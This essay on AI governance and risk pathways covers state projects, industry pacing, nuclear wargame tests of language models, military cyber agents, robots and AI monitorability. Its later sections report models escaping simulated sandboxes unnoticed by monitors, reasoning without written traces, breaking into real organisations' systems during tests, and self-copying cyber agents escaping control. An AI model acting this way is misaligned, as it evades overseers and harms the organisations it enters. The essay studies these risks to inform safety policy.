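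Belfield proposes a joint project between companies and the governments of the United States and its allies. It would start with a pilot, grow if that went well, absorb the remaining frontier projects, and finally negotiate with adversaries. To support the project, an international agency would check each country's regulation of large training runs, as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. A supporting treaty would allow only countries that passed these checks to import the most advanced chips.

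The treaty could work because few companies make those chips. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three suppliers, whereas the regulated kinds of nuclear equipment have 6 to 59 manufacturers each. He acknowledges that the plan relies on frontier AI continuing to need enormous amounts of compute. If better algorithms let a small data centre train a frontier model, controlling chips would no longer be enough.

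Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) examines a more extreme possibility, in which the first project improves its AI so quickly that it effectively becomes a world government. A private company is least likely to get that far, because its own government is much stronger at first and can take it over. If a company did succeed, power would probably go to its chief executive or largest shareholders. If the first project is going to become a world government, the note favors one run by several democracies, so that if one country became authoritarian, the others could oppose it.

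Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, weighted roughly by population. One vote per country would give around 100 small countries at least 100 times as much power per person as the United States, while one vote per person would let a country gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. The arrangement would expire after a set number of years, as the original agreement for the satellite organisation Intelsat did. Countries outside the project would receive large benefits and guarantees of their sovereignty, since they might otherwise try to steal the weights or attack the data centres. The note makes this case only for a world where a rapid takeover is a serious possibility, so it does not contradict Forethought's doubts about a single project.

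Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the American government should merge the companies, but sets out seven safety features for a project if it does:

1. Staff report dangerous abilities quickly, and have protection if they disagree with their managers.
2. Both technical staff and leaders can trigger an emergency pause, and each new stage requires evidence that it is safe.
3. A board of technical experts has legal power from Congress to block new training runs.
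4. Auditors and a separate risk team check the project from inside.
5. A geopolitics team tracks rivals and plans for crises, such as theft of the weights or an attempt to seize power from within.
6. Another team develops ways to verify international limits on AI.
7. The board sets limits on how far AI may automate the project's own research.

For urgent reports she suggests copying CRITIC, the American system for sending intelligence warnings to the president, which cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year, around 1960. A fast warning helps only if someone can act on it, so the board's power matters most. A president who wanted to win a race could pressure the board or ask Congress to change the law, and there would be no other Western project to take a more cautious path.

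### Slowing down without merging

In 2026 several companies tried to ease the race while staying separate. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, paused training after the company's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Some of his researchers signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that AI's abilities had to grow more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace at Anthropic were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing".

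On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and commercially it may be, since a company with a three-month lead would lose half of it.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. This limits the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the wait far too short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach extremely dangerous abilities, in which case the waits would total only 12 weeks.

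The AI Futures Project, a research group, has a model of how AI might advance to superintelligence. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the model to study waiting periods, including the longer one that Amodei wants for the whole industry. The group's own *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed a limit on how much compute companies may use to make AI more capable.

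| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays |
|---|---|---|

| 14-day wait for each new model | 37 days | Superintelligence |
| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days | Superintelligence |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year | A runaway feedback loop in AI research |

A waiting period applies to every new model, but Gould and Bostock point out that researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. By their estimates, both waits are much shorter than the extra "year or two" Amodei hoped for.

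Larsen and Dean's cap would require companies to give up much more. In their example, a developer spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and would have to shift most of that to serving customers or safety work. Companies would disclose how they used their chips, and an independent auditor would check the disclosures. This would address the trust problem because each company could see that its rivals were also limiting their capabilities research.

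Amodei wants legislation that would put outside evaluators inside companies and limit the speed of automated research. But he opposes a full pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate with China. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so a slowdown only in the United States can't be enough. If he is right, merging the American companies would not be enough either, because the lead would still be too short even with the extra year.

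OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit on the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman write that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, but that developers should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that under their plan, companies would agree on a series of limits and have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

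Companies need a common measure to set a shared limit on AI models. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki had suggested perplexity a week earlier. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. It is the number *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of the average penalty that pretraining lowers. An average penalty of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity.

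Perplexity is easy to calculate and hard to dispute, as long as everyone uses the same text and adjusts for differences in how models divide it into tokens. The text must also stay secret so that models can't memorise it. A larger problem is that perplexity measures text prediction, while much of the recent progress in code and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning. A company that had reached the limit could keep making its agents more capable without improving their perplexity.

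## How harm would unfold on each route

How much a slowdown would help depends partly on how an AI system would come to cause harm. Yampolskiy (2015) made what he believed was the first systematic attempt to classify the possibilities. His paper, *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, sorts them by four causes of danger and by whether a system becomes dangerous before or after deployment, which gives eight pathways.

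| Cause | Example before deployment | Example after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Someone's deliberate act | An armed force builds a cyber weapon | A hacker reverses a medical AI's goal, and it tries to cause cancer |
| A mistake | Designers give the system the wrong goal | The system misunderstands a command |
| The surroundings | Researchers run a program they found in a signal from space | A cosmic ray changes one bit of the system's memory |
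| The system itself | It develops its own goals while improving itself | It behaves well for years and then tries to take over |

Yampolskiy thought deliberate design was the most dangerous cause, because someone who wants an AI to do harm can build in all the other faults too. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, used his scheme as the starting point for its own classification of causes.

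Yampolskiy's scheme does not classify risks by who builds the system. He mentions armed forces as the makers of robot soldiers and cyber weapons, but he puts a wrong goal in the same category whether the designers work for a chatbot company or a secret weapons programme. The consequences could be very different, because millions of customers might notice the chatbot's odd behaviour within days, while only a few people would be in a position to notice the weapon's. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sorts risks in more detail, along seven dimensions. One of them separates harm that people cause from harm that AI causes, but none separates armies from companies.

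Comparing the routes therefore also requires asking how fast the system's ability grows, how much warning outsiders get, what the system can already reach, whether anyone can stop or recall it, and whose aims it serves.

### Escalation in a military crisis

A conflict escalates when each side answers the other's last move with a stronger one, or makes a stronger move first because it expects the other to do so. In 1965 the strategist Herman Kahn described escalation as a ladder of 44 rungs, from diplomatic protest to all-out nuclear war. Leaders can also de-escalate, but they need time to find out whether, for example, a missile launch was an accident. Military AI could make escalation more likely by reacting before anyone has checked what happened, or by advising leaders to escalate.

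In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how language models behave in such a crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against a copy of itself.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended action, and then chose its actual one. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, which ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war and were shown as descriptions without numbers. To imitate accidents, the software occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one and told only the side that had made the choice.

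At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game. In most of their games, the models also used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield rather than the enemy's homeland.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical weapons | Games in which it reached the level of a strategic nuclear threat | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
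| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini's one all-out war was deliberate, while GPT-5.2's two happened when simulated accidents escalated choices that were already extreme. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, but no model chose any of them, even when it was losing badly. Threats seldom worked, and after one side took a nuclear step, the other reduced its level of force only 25% of the time.

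GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. Someone who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it was cautious. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the particular scenarios they came with.

The experiment was small, and every game had a winner, which may have encouraged the models to treat nuclear war as something to win. A larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much less use of nuclear weapons. It asked eight American and Chinese models to advise particular countries in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. It asked each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but recommended threatening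 to use them 8% to 22% of the time.

The advice was also unstable. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of them, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked once wouldn't know that a second try might produce the opposite advice. Answers also depended on the country being advised. On average, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies.

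The two results may differ partly because Jensen and colleagues asked for a single decision, while Payne's open-ended games lasted about 22 turns on average. If a model had a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons at each of 20 independent decisions, the chance that it would do so at least once would be 33%. This is only an illustration, because decisions in a real crisis depend on one another and the two experiments mostly used different models. But it suggests that testing a model on a single decision can make it look safer than it would be in a long crisis.

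Companies built all the models in both experiments. The risk of escalation therefore comes from armed forces using AI, and doesn't require a military programme to build general AI first. A model trained for war might be more aggressive or more disciplined than these. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues, but a leader could keep that promise and still rely heavily on a model's advice.

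### Military cyber agents

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, think that people who worry about military AI pay too much attention to killer robots and too little to software that plans and carries out cyberattacks by itself. Their argument has four steps:

1. States want weapons that can shut down electricity, fuel and water, because threatening these services puts pressure on a whole society.
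2. Small states have an extra motive. They can't afford nuclear weapons, but an automatic cyber weapon could retaliate even if an attack had destroyed or cut off their government.
3. Fear of falling behind pushes states to deploy such agents before they have tested them properly.
4. An agent that escaped its makers' control could copy itself to machines in many countries, and defenders could not be sure they had removed it until they had found every copy.

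The main difference between such an agent and a rogue drone is that the agent can copy itself. A drone needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance, so it can do only limited damage before it stops. Dubber and Lazar compare the loss of one armed robot to an industrial accident. Software needs computers and electricity, but it doesn't carry supplies that run out.

When they wrote, there was no public evidence that any state had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. They thought the technology was weakest at planning and directing a whole operation. In December 2026, AISI reported that two commercial models had broken into a well-defended simulated network without human help, which makes that weakness much less reassuring now. There is no comparable evidence that an agent could survive for long on other people's machines.

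Dubber and Lazar answer the objection that AI agents are too fragile to work unsupervised against an enemy who is trying to confuse them. They reply that computer networks follow published rules and are much easier to interpret than a battlefield. The computer worms WannaCry and NotPetya could not adapt at all, yet they caused more than $14 billion of damage in 2017. Dubber and Lazar also answer the objection that a large model would be easy to spot as it moved between networks, pointing out that companies have failed to notice thieves copying hundreds of gigabytes of data.

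The size of the model would still limit an escaped agent to relatively few places where it could run well, because a frontier model needs powerful AI chips that most of the world's computers don't have. Investigators would therefore know where to look first. Dubber and Lazar accept that splitting a model among distant machines would slow it down, but they regard this as an engineering problem that a well-funded state could solve within a few years. If smaller models continue to improve, the number of possible hiding places will grow anyway.

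Most of the remedies are familiar. Operators can divide networks into separate parts, keep manual controls for water and power, and store essential records on paper. These measures would also help against human hackers and criminals using stolen commercial AI models, so they are useful whichever route comes first.

### The Geneva decision on autonomous weapons

Governments have begun working on rules for military AI, but mainly for its physical forms. On 21 November 2026, the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly harmful arms, agreed to start drafting an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. These weapons can select and attack targets without a person's approval. The drafting should take two years.

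*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and others with the technology did not want to restrict themselves. Every decision needed unanimous agreement, and some countries objected even to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "elaborate" in the mandate. Its president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thoni, said the work should clarify which weapons humanitarian law already forbids and which countries could regulate instead. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

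Even if the drafting succeeds, a text is unlikely before late 2028, and a country that rejects binding rules can hold it up. AI is progressing faster than that, and the Pentagon plans to have its Autonomous Warfare Command working by October 2027.

An agreement could still reduce some risks of escalation. For example, if it required a person to approve each attack, two countries' drones could not start a battle by reacting to each other. An agreement would probably do little about cyber agents, which can cause deaths by cutting off power but may not count as lethal weapons. Inspectors can't easily check for a cyber weapon the way they can count missiles or take a drone apart, and a state that reveals how its cyber weapon works makes it useless. Dubber and Lazar therefore doubt that a ban on cyber agents would work, and worry that it would make defenders complacent.

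### Secrecy in a state project

A state project outside the armed forces might never control a weapon, but it would probably be secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, argued against such secrecy in a 2025 essay, *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical*. He expected that whoever built general AI would by default keep it secret for months while using it to build even more capable systems. He thought this would increase the risks of losing control and of a few people gaining too much power.

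Secrecy increases the risk of losing control because it leaves very few people to look for faults. Most AI safety experts would not know that the system existed. The few who did would be busy, would depend on the project for their jobs, and might all share its assumptions. If each qualified reviewer independently had a 1% chance of noticing a particular dangerous fault, the chance that at least one would notice it would be 26% with 30 reviewers and 95% with 300. In practice people overlook the same things, so extra reviewers help less than this, but outsiders are useful partly because they are less likely to share the insiders' blind spots.

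Secrecy concentrates power because those who know about the system can use it before courts, legislators, newspapers or anyone else knows there is something to object to. The project's leaders could ask the AI for political or military advice, or secretly prepare the kind of coup that Davidson and colleagues describe.

The main reply is that openness spreads dangerous abilities. A published model can help criminals and hostile governments as well as researchers, and nobody can take it back. Dubber and Lazar cite the case of the Shadow Brokers, a group that published hacking tools the US National Security Agency had developed. Criminals were soon using them. An AI agent could spread in the same way, so they want researchers to weigh the dangers before releasing weights or code. Openness can also make a race worse by showing rivals how close they are, as the model by Armstrong and colleagues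 implies. Kokotajlo himself once thought openness would be worse for this reason, but changed his mind.

Much of this disagreement disappears if openness doesn't have to include the weights. A government could publish what its AI can do, what goals it trained the AI to pursue, and why it believes the AI is safe, while keeping the weights and training methods secret. It could also let independent experts with security clearances examine the system. Rivals would learn that the AI existed and roughly how capable it was, which would add to the pressure on them, but they couldn't run it. This limited openness addresses concentrated power better than hidden faults, because a fault may be visible only to people who can experiment with the model.

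Commercial secrecy creates a milder form of the same problem. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that rapid progress has outpaced several risk management practices, and that risks now emerge while developers are still building a system. A test just before release may therefore come too late. Companies at least have rivals, customers and outside evaluators who can find out something about their models, while a secret state project might have none of these. The government could switch off its own computers in an emergency, but only insiders would know about the emergency.

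### Robots and physical reach

Robots would probably give outsiders the most time to prepare. A software company can start another million copies of a model as soon as it has enough chips, while a robot maker has to buy motors, gears and batteries and assemble each machine. If manufacturers shipped 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and doubled their output every year, the total shipped would not pass a million until 2030. Manufacturers would also need to build factories and order parts. Other companies and governments would notice this, and analysts already count humanoid shipments every quarter.

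A few badly behaved robots would be a local problem. People could avoid them, cut off their power or take them apart, and most humanoids run for only a few hours on a charge. A failure early in the spread of robots would injure or kill people, but would also give manufacturers and regulators a chance to correct the fault before many more robots were built.

The danger is greater if the failure comes late, when millions of robots work in homes, power stations, warehouses and hospitals. They could then do physical harm without having to persuade or pay anyone. A country whose robots maintained the electricity grid and delivered its food also could not switch them all off for a month while engineers looked for a fault. If robots also mined the materials and ran the factories that made and repaired other robots, rogue robots would no longer be limited by their dependence on people for parts and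 repairs.

Faults in robots can also affect many machines at once. Suppose each of ten million robots had an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a serious accident on any day. That would mean about ten accidents a day, which hospitals and insurers could cope with. But if the robots all ran the same model, one bad update or a hack of the manufacturer could make millions of them fail on the same day. Yampolskiy thought hacking would be particularly dangerous when the system was inside an armed robot.

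This weakens the case for relying on early warning. Counting factories shows how many robots there are, but not how capable their software will be next month. A fleet that people accepted because it could only carry boxes might gain much broader abilities from a software update. Regulators could reduce the danger by requiring manufacturers to test each update on a few robots first and to include a physical off switch that the software can't override. For imported robots, regulators would also have to consider that the manufacturer's government might order an update.

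These claims rest on argument because nobody has yet depended on a large fleet of general-purpose robots. However, the industry's record so far strongly supports the first claim, that producing robots takes time and is easy to see.

### What connected software can break into

Software that is already online can cause harm without a factory or an army, because so much of modern life depends on computers. In the 2026 testing incidents, models under test entered real organisations' systems. In response, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened its own security, and then reported a large increase in what the newest models could do.

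AISI measures this with cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for models to attack. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved a much harder range, without human help, in every run they completed. That range, Zero Energy, has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never solved it.

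Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. These results are strong evidence, but not proof, that the model always succeeds. If its success rate were 78%, it would have about a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. No security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally make the model refuse to help with hacking, so the results don't show that an ordinary customer could use it to break into a company. They are more relevant to someone who has the model's weights. A thief or a government with a copy could probably remove the safeguards, and the developer's own staff may use versions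 without them.

Even with those reservations, models improved strikingly fast, going from first completing an easy range to reliably completing AISI's hardest one in about eight months. Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses before attackers do, but they have to repair old equipment that they may not be able to switch off. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

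### Whether anyone would notice

When a model misbehaves on its developer's own servers, the developer can stop it if someone notices in time. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual method, in which a second AI model reviews the first model's actions and the reasoning the first model writes while planning them. The second model can block an action or alert a person.

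Written reasoning is useful to a monitor only if the model needs to write it. AISI tested this by asking models to solve mathematics problems without showing any working. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition mathematics student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the comparison could solve problems that would take such a student about six minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing could also work out a harmful plan without leaving a record of it, although the test does not show that any model has done so.

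AISI also told models to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions. In the most weakly protected setup, Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The experiment measures what a model can do when told to, and provides little evidence of how often it would try on its own.

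Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Verma (2026) notes in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that AI companies quickly strengthened the barriers around their models after the summer's incidents, but argues that a barrier is much less useful if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it.

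METR reached a similar conclusion about Anthropic in its October 2026 review of the company's risk report. Anthropic had said that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal if the risk were higher. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

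METR based its agreement on the models' limited ability, which is only a temporary protection. If models keep improving and monitoring does not, METR could reach a different conclusion from the same review a year later, even if the company still trains and supervises its models in the same way.

One advantage of connected software is that a developer holding the only copy of the weights can withdraw the model from everyone at once, as Anthropic did after the export directive of June 2026. But withdrawing a model will become more disruptive as hospitals, banks and government offices come to depend on it.

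### The routes compared

In the table, E marks entries based mainly on evidence, such as a measurement, an experiment or a past event, and A marks those based mainly on argument. Most of the evidence is about company software because that is the only kind of frontier AI outsiders have been able to study closely. A lack of evidence about the other routes is therefore not a sign that they are safer.

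| Question | Military system | State project | Robot | Connected company software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How fast does ability grow? | About as fast as the company models it adapts (A) | Perhaps a year ahead of separate companies, if it pools their chips (A) | Numbers grow slowly because factories need parts (E), but an update could add abilities overnight (A) | Very fast, from an easy cyber range to AISI's hardest in eight months (E) |
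| What warning do outsiders get? | Little, especially for cyber agents (A) | Little about its abilities (A), though large data centres are visible from space (E) | Several years of visible production (A), but little notice of a bad update (A) | Public releases and outside tests (E), though stronger models exist inside companies first and monitoring is weakening (E) |
| What can it already reach? | Classified networks and military planning (E), and possibly weapons (A) | Laboratories and closed government networks (A) | Only its immediate surroundings while robots are few (E), but essential services if they become common (A) | Anything online with a weakness it can find, including real organisations during tests (E) |
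| Can anyone stop or recall it? | A drone runs out of fuel (E), but defenders might never find every copy of a cyber agent (A) | The government can switch it off, but outsiders may not know they should demand it (A) | Yes while robots are few, but only at great cost once a country depends on them (A) | Yes while the developer has the only weights, as in June 2026 (E), but not after publication or theft (A) |
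| Whose aims does it serve? | Commanders' aims, unless it escalates a conflict they wanted to limit (A) | Those of the few officials who control it (A) | The owner's and the maker's, and possibly those of the maker's government (A) | The company's and its customers', within limits that a government can try to change (E) |
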